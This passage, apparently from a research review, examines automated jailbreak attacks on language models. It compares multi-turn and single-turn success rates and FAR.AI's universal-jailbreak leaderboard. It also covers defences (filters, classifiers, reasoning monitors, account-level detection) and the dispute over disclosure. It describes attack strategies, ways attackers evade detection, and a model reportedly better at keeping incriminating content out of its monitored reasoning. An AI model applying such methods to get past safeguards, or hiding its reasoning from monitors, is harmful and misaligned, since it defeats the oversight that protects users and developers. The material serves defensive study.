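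*A Framework for Adaptive Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Narula, Rafiei Asl and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures, but they probably do not independently confirm those of Rahman and colleagues. The two papers give identical rates wherever they list the same earlier attack on the same model. Four of Narula and colleagues' rates for Mistral-7B also match Rahman and colleagues' rates for Llama-3-70B, a different model. Narula and colleagues' claim that their attack beats the best earlier one by 13.9 points on Mistral-7B depends on one of these four rates.

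### Comparisons with people

Rahman and colleagues use only automated attacks for comparison. Russinovich and colleagues come closer to comparing automated attacks with human ones, because they tried ten tasks by hand on seven chat systems and later included the same ten in a test of Crescendomation. They succeeded by hand in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system, with at most four attempts at each. In two of the 69, Gemini's output filter blocked the result, but they confirmed the jailbreak on a version without the filter.

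Crescendomation did somewhat worse on Llama-2 70B and Claude 3 than on the other models. Russinovich and colleagues cite their manual success on Llama-2 as a sign that the program could improve. But the results can't show whether the manual or automated attacks were better, because the manual testers had invented the attack, the program had ten runs per task, and some of the manual tests used chat products with extra safety instructions.

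Scale AI's J2, from 2025, has a stronger claim to match people. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* cites Kritz and colleagues for the statement that the most capable attacker models perform on par with experienced human red-teamers. It gives no success rates or budgets for this, so it isn't clear whether the models and the humans had the same number of turns and attempts. Li and colleagues' comparison was unequal in this respect, since only their human testers could hold conversations.

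### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It covers 15 closed models, with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and benefits if customers conclude that models need more protection.

The last column below tests how much repetition alone could explain. If every single-turn prompt had the same independent chance of success *p*, then *n* prompts would match a multi-turn rate *m* when

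*n* = ln(1 − *m*) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Single prompts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | Below 1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | Below 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
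| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | Below 1 |

The three other Claude models had multi-turn rates of about 13 to 14 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had rates of about 12 to 13 per cent. With roughly 466 multi-turn attacks per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so these results don't reliably rank the models.

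Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often because they give the attacker more attempts, rather than because of a weakness specific to conversation. GPT-5.4's rate is nine times as high under multi-turn attack, but about ten independent prompts would produce the same rise, and five to seven would produce most of the other increases. Crescendomation allows ten turns and X-Teaming seven, so an attacker could get enough extra attempts in a conversation of normal length. Real attempts aren't independent, and this calculation doesn't prove that repetition caused the increases, but the two rates alone aren't enough to rule it out.

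Amazon's Nova models are the exception, with much lower success rates under multi-turn attack. The two tests almost certainly used different requests, because an attacker with several turns can always open with the best single prompt and so should do at least as well. Conley and Chang say that Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, and the Nova models may be especially weak against those prompts. If the requests differ, the increases on other models can't measure the effect of conversation either.

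The type of conversation made a modest difference overall. Role-play had the highest success rate of the five strategies analysed, at 29.9 per cent, and Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest, at 20.0 per cent. Grok's multi-turn success rate was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on. This comparison is cleaner than the one between single-turn and multi-turn attacks because the model and tests were the same.

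SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, with a maximum success rate of 92.78 per cent on Mistral Large-2. Both studies test models without the extra filters that a finished product may have.

### Scoring a whole conversation

A conversation is harder to judge than a single reply, because the harmful intent may be clear only from earlier messages.

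*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the scoring method can matter. The program it describes competed in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where it had five-turn conversations with specially protected coding assistants and tried to get them to write malicious code or explain how to carry out cyberattacks. An automatic tool analysed the code, and human annotations also counted towards the final score.

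| Tournament | Automatic tool | Final score, including human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 34.9% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 12.3% |

The tool may have missed many successes because code analysis can't detect a harmful explanation in prose. It also overstated RedTWIZ's progress. By its count, RedTWIZ was 2.7 times as successful in the second tournament as in the first, but the final score rose by only a quarter.

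Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Horal and colleagues tested three models on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless explanations that people had labelled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 27 per cent of the harmful explanations, Llama 3.3 70B found 67 per cent and Mixtral found 77 per cent, but Mixtral also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. If exactly half of the sample was harmful, their verdicts would have given success rates of about 16, 40 and 57 per cent on the same conversations.

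*SEMA* (2026) judges only the final reply in each conversation, for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. This stops longer conversations from producing extra false positives, but it may miss a harmful answer that the target gives earlier.

### Do the turns matter, or only the extra attempts?

Some evidence suggests that holding a conversation helps an attack even without extra attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single-turn and multi-turn attacks one attempt each at the same harmful goals, and the multi-turn attacks exposed more weaknesses. However, the single-turn prompts all came from one attack program, so a better program might have narrowed the gap.

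*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a larger difference. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time against a model protected by the Circuit Breakers defence. In earlier work, various single-turn attacks that the defence had not been trained on averaged only 3.8 per cent. But each Crescendo attack could use ten turns and ten deletions, and the paper's automated judges sometimes misapplied its definition of success. Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers every time with an attacker trained against it, so the gap may reflect weak single-turn attacks more than a weakness specific to conversations.

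A more controlled experiment found little benefit from extra turns. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to make another AI agent misuse its tools. One version could send up to three messages, while the other could send only one but had a larger token allowance. On the hardest training tasks, the multi-turn version reached a peak success rate of 77.4 per cent and the single-turn version 73.1 per cent. Both learned to write prompts of about 70 tokens, and the multi-turn version did not need an elaborate plan. However, three turns may be too few for gradual escalation, and persuading an agent to use a tool is a different task from getting it to write forbidden text.

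Another way to test whether turns matter is to put all the attacker's messages into one prompt, as *M2S* (2025) does with multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. According to AIM Intelligence's *Quick-Take One-Shot is Enough* (2025), a company blog post about this work, the single prompts succeeded 95.9 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B and beat the original conversations on GPT-4o by 17.5 percentage points. If these figures hold up, an attack can work without a conversation with the target. The attacker may still need a conversation to find the right sequence of messages, since M2S starts with conversations that people have already written.

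More attempts help multi-turn attacks too. Against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist such attacks, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 70.7 per cent with 10 plans to 97.6 per cent with 40. Four independent sets of ten plans, each with a 70.7 per cent chance, would succeed 99.3 per cent of the time, so extra attempts are enough to explain the increase. *SEMA* also finds that success rises with the number of attempts, even though its attacker writes all its messages before the target replies to any of them.

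*MT-JailBench* (2026) compares five multi-turn attacks with the same number of turns, retries and messages to the target. All five hold conversations, so the comparison can't show how much conversation itself helps. Measuring that would take an experiment in which the same attacker sends the same number of messages about the same requests, but the target keeps its earlier answers in context in only half of the trials.

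Amy Chang, one of the Cisco study's researchers, argues in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that real attackers don't stop at the first refusal. This is a good reason to test models against persistent attackers, whether they continue a conversation or start new ones, but a developer choosing a defence also needs to know which method works better. If attackers need only one long conversation, limiting repeated attempts would do little to stop them. A filter that reads whole conversations would have little effect on attackers who start afresh each time.

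## How well do current systems withstand automated attacks, and what protects them?

Current systems differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tried the same jailbreaks on four leading models. It found hundreds that worked reliably on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none that worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI thinks the latter two resisted better because Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on layered defences for more than a year.

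### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in any one domain.

FAR.AI built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of presenting the request, and the others add something to it, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up question. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, of which FAR.AI tested 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 by hand, using components that tend to work well.

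Each combination went through up to three rounds:

1. The program tries it on eight requests in each domain. It advances in a domain if it succeeds on at least four.
2. It faces 24 new requests in that domain and again has to succeed on half.
3. It faces all 72 requests in the domain and has to succeed on 75 per cent.

The first round alone takes 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 prompts per model, without counting follow-up questions.

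The program sent the prompts and scored the replies without human help. Three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, assessed how far each reply complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted only if all three accepted it. Language models also wrote most of the requests, and outside experts reviewed half of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
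|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 1.8 per cent and 46 per cent. The expert's knowledge therefore made a combination 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. But the random combinations still showed where each model was weak, since both sets of attacks tended to do best in the same domains.

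The zeros for Claude and GPT apply only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded any attack that uses the target's replies to improve its next prompt. This rules out PAIR, TAP and genetic algorithms, the search methods covered by most research on automated jailbreaking, as well as adaptive conversations like those that raised most models' failure rates in Cisco's test. They say that running such a search against every model would cost too much, and they expect adaptive attacks to do better on the strongest models.

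### What the prices mean

The dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and don't include the cost of building it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, overstates what $58 buys by describing an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew harmful information in every domain. The full report defines the $58 figure as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one domain. None of the expert's combinations was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

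The figure of $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because the search found no universal combination whose cost could be measured. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations were universal, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5 per cent of the time. The true share is therefore probably no higher than 0.3 per cent, but that could still mean as many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations work.

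Errors by the judges probably made the counts too low. On 600 replies that people also labelled, the judges counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. With those error rates, by Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, a combination would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to get a measured rate of 75 per cent. The judges presumably miss fewer of the detailed answers that the best jailbreaks produce, since otherwise 385 combinations would be unlikely to have passed on Grok.

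A model can also fail fairly often without having a universal jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reported that about 5 per cent of PAIR's and TAP's attempts on Fable 5 succeeded. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because attacks can succeed occasionally without any single combination reaching 75 per cent in a domain.

Both models that withstood this test have had problems outside it. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, within days of its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic dealt with the problem, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call that jailbreak alleged and narrow. They also report a universal jailbreak that got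 GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Newer models and system cards

All four models in the table now have successors. Most of the newer evidence comes from system cards, documents in which developers report their own tests of a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two automated jailbreak tests. In the first, attacker models including GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of prompts aimed at earlier GPT models, and OpenAI measured how often Astra refused them. In the second, attackers read Astra's answers and adjusted their strategy over several turns. They were allowed *n* attempts, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests.

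An attacker model that helped train Astra would be a poor test of it, because Astra might have learned to resist that attacker's methods and little else. OpenAI therefore took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, and used only such attackers for the multi-turn tests. This makes it more likely that the improvement carries over to new attacks, though OpenAI chose the attackers itself.

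OpenAI acknowledges that the fixed prompts exaggerate the improvement, because the attackers had designed them to break older models. A separate comparison in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) may have the same bias. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

Sol resisted 59 per cent of OpenAI's attack prompts, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested the same model through OpenAI's commercial interface. OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the finished product. If the 59 per cent also comes from the model alone, the contrast suggests that the classifiers provide much of the protection. This is only an indication, because OpenAI and FAR.AI used different prompts.

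The results for prompt injection look even better. Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of automated attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives a success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1 per cent for one attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would have been about 38 per cent. Some scenarios are probably much harder than others, so an attacker gains little by retrying a hard one. For Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent.

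The outside tester Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks in December. It pays for the tracker itself, although it also carries out private evaluations for AI developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest prompt-injection rate, at 2.3 per cent within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3 per cent. These rates don't cover jailbreaks, so Google's low rate doesn't show that it has fixed the jailbreak weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. On jailbreaks, iAfrica says only that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

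New versions aren't always harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported in November that it had adjusted what these two models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Anthropic found in an automated audit that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

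### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is. If the prompt has *n* tokens, and a language model gives token *i* a probability of *p*<sub>i</sub> after reading the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub> ).

Suppose every token in an ordinary question has a probability of 0.1, and every token in a nonsense suffix has a probability of 0.0001. The question has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix 10,000, so a filter with a limit of 1,000 would block only the suffix. But if an attacker adds 20 suffix tokens to 80 ordinary ones, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40. The filter therefore has to check short stretches of text as well as the whole.

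This defence works best against GCG and genetic algorithms that evolve strings of tokens. It does little against PAIR and TAP, which write normal sentences, as Chao and colleagues found when they tested PAIR. The filter takes little compute because a small model can calculate the probabilities. A strict limit might also block harmless prompts that contain serial numbers, unusual code or a language that was rare in the small model's training data.

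### Training on known attacks

Developers also train the chat model itself to refuse jailbreaks they have found. This training is most effective against prompts that many people copy. Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of public jailbreaks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the popular ones.

A model can learn to refuse one prompt without learning to refuse variations of it, as Yu and colleagues found. Genetic algorithms and attacker models can produce these variations quickly, so training has to include many variations of each attack, which the same tools can supply. The model could still learn to refuse anything that resembles an attack. If most of the jailbreaks in its training data were stories about bakers, it might start refusing to write stories about bakers.

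### Classifiers and other monitors

A safeguard classifier can catch an attack that has already worked on the chat model. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the reply. For example, someone might get a baking chatbot to write a story in which a character reads out a lemon-cake recipe. The prompt may be classified as a harmless request for fiction, but the reply contains quantities and an oven temperature, so the output classifier has a good chance of detecting the recipe.

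Output classifiers pose a particular problem for automated attackers. PAIR and TAP need a reply that their own judge can identify as harmful, and such a reply is also easier for the developer's classifier to detect. An attacker can ask for an encoded answer, but then the judge must be able to decode it.

Timm and colleagues recommend several additions for attacks that disguise the text or spread the request over many messages:

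- Filters should recognise common encodings and read text inside images.
- They should check the whole conversation.
- A monitor can read the model's private reasoning, where a plan to comply may be visible even if the final answer is encoded.
- A classifier can examine the chat model's internal activity as it writes. Changing the wording may not be enough to fool it, because it responds to how the model has interpreted the request.

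OpenAI added this last kind of classifier for GPT-5.6. Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful, because OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol could and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

Layered defences multiply each other's effect if the layers fail independently. If the chat model answers 10 per cent of attack prompts and the classifier misses 5 per cent of harmful replies, only 0.5 per cent of attacks get through both. But an automated search keeps the prompts that get through, and a prompt that confuses the chat model may also confuse a classifier trained on similar data. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they attacked after adapting their methods to each one. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, reported an automated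 attack that evaded deployed classifiers which had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming.

### Repeated queries as a warning sign

Searching for a jailbreak usually takes many attempts, up to 90 per request for PAIR and tens of thousands for an *Open Sesame* string, and the company that runs the model can record all of them. Most of these prompts fail, and many are variations on the same request, a pattern few ordinary users would produce.

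A developer can therefore look for accounts whose behaviour is suspicious overall, even if no single prompt is. It could use the same signs of automation that Mulla and colleagues used to identify scripts on Crucible.

Suppose a classifier flags half of an attacker's prompts but only one in 1,000 of an ordinary user's, and the company reviews any account with three flags in 30 prompts. The company would catch almost every attacker, while an ordinary user would have about a 4 in 1,000,000 chance of a review. This depends on the classifier rarely flagging ordinary prompts. If it flagged 5 per cent of them, 19 per cent of ordinary users would reach three flags. Some ordinary users would also be flagged far more often than others. A biologist might get dozens of flags in an afternoon, so the company would also have to check whether the flagged prompts look like repeated attempts at one forbidden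 request.

OpenAI blocks misuse as it happens and looks for it afterwards. For accounts it considers higher-risk, it makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests and gives its monitors more context. This may also hinder an automated search for jailbreaks, since a prompt that nearly worked before the change may no longer be close to working. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Keeping records that long would let a company notice a search that someone runs slowly.

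Attackers can make themselves harder to notice by spreading their prompts over many accounts. They can also do most of the search on an open model and send only the most promising prompts to the target, as GCG does when its suffixes transfer. Someone who gets a universal prompt from another person doesn't need to search. FAR.AI notes in its announcement that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, in which case each company may see only part of the search.

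This defence also requires the developer to run the model. If users run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no record of their prompts, and users can usually leave out any separate filters. The main protection left is the model's training to refuse, which further training can undo.

### False refusals and computing costs

Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. thezvi estimates that about 5 per cent of ordinary queries trigger Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by passing flagged requests to an older model instead of refusing them. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so legitimate security researchers gain little from the newer model.

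Because real attacks are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless requests can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are malicious and the classifier flags 95 per cent of those. It would catch 95 malicious requests and wrongly flag 49,995 harmless ones, or about 526 for each malicious request caught.

Developers can reduce false alarms by improving the classifier or by loosening the rules on what it blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, but outsiders would need to confirm this with new attacks. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, that model's classifiers are triggered 85 per cent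 less often than Fable's. Some of that reduction comes from a change in the rules. Opus 5 is less capable of cyberattacks than Fable's underlying model, and Anthropic lets it analyse source code.

Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. For the baking chatbot, a request for the forbidden recipe might be paired with a question about where lemons grow. *Fortress* separately scores how much harmful content a model produces and how often it refuses the harmless prompts, which are false refusals.

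The computation required is harder to compare, because developers publish few figures. A classifier with a tenth as many parameters as the chat model would add very roughly a tenth to the computation if it read every prompt and reply once. Classifiers that use the chat model's internal activity can add much less, since the chat model has already done most of the calculation. Monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions takes more computation. OpenAI does this whenever Astra uses tools, mainly to stop the model from acting without permission, and describes the computation required as significant.

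### How developers use automated attacks

Developers use the same kinds of search to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI uses attacker models to search for jailbreaks, then trains new models to resist them and extends its classifiers to cover them. Before the next release, it repeats the old attacks to check that they still fail (regression testing), then runs new searches with its latest attacker models.

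Suppose an attacker model finds that the baking chatbot will reveal its recipe in a story. The developer could have the attacker write 1,000 varied stories, train the chatbot on 800 of them and save 200 for testing. If the chatbot refuses the 200, it has probably learned to handle stories of this kind. The developer still needs a different attacker to test whether the chatbot would reveal the recipe in a poem. The developer also has to test ordinary requests for stories, because a chatbot that refused all fiction would pass the first test.

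Regression tests can only confirm that old attacks still fail. The human attacks that Wallace and colleagues replayed on GPT-5.6 all failed, but that did not rule out someone finding a new universal jailbreak for the same model. The tests are still worth running because a later change can undo a fix. Without them, OpenAI might have missed the drop in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2.

Finding more attacks doesn't help if nobody can check them. Help Net Security, writing about Dreadnode's red-teaming agent, imagines a security team facing a dashboard with 232 critical findings. Some may be errors by the automated judge, and the team has to decide which of the others matter for its product. Training a model on the judge's errors could also make it worse by teaching it to refuse requests it had handled properly.

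### The dispute over publishing attacks

Researchers disagree about how much of an attack to publish and whether to warn the developer first. Dreadnode, for example, tested Meta's Llama Scout and published the model's harmful replies word for word in its paper, including malicious code and steps for chemical synthesis. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication or checked whether later versions of the model were still vulnerable.

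Dheekonda says the work was meant mainly to raise awareness and demonstrate the research. He argues that the attack techniques were already public and defenders need to test their systems continuously before real attackers do. He accepts that the agent also makes attacks easier for people who couldn't have written the scripts themselves.

This is a reasonable defence of publishing the method, but a weaker one of publishing the replies, because someone who reads a harmful answer in a paper no longer needs a jailbreak to get it. Printing the replies does let readers check whether the judge was right to count them as successes, which matters here because the same model acted as attacker and judge. But researchers can allow such checks without making the replies public. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report, sent the full version to the developers before release, and offers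 it to governments and established researchers on request.

Advance warning would also have achieved less than usual because Llama Scout is an open-weight model. Meta could improve later versions but couldn't repair the copies people had already downloaded. It isn't clear who at Meta would have handled the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

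In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the makers of Grok about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of their developers. He says that even with personal contacts, he has no guarantee that a company will act on what he reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But participants must sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to publish a finding without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. Secrecy protects the public while the jailbreak still works, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that afterwards it mainly protects the company's reputation. It may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company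 whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports of jailbreaks, notify every affected company and set a deadline for repairs, after which the researcher could publish. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. Deciding what to publish would be harder than deciding when, because a description of a repaired jailbreak may help someone find a close variant that still works, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw completely.

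Companies and researchers also disagree about which findings are serious. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft scale, open for comment until December 21, 2026, which gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3 for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

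The first score, for added capability, matters most. A jailbreak gets a 0 if it only provides help that an attacker could already get from other tools. Attack success rates don't measure this, so an attack that succeeds on nearly every request could still rank low on this scale.
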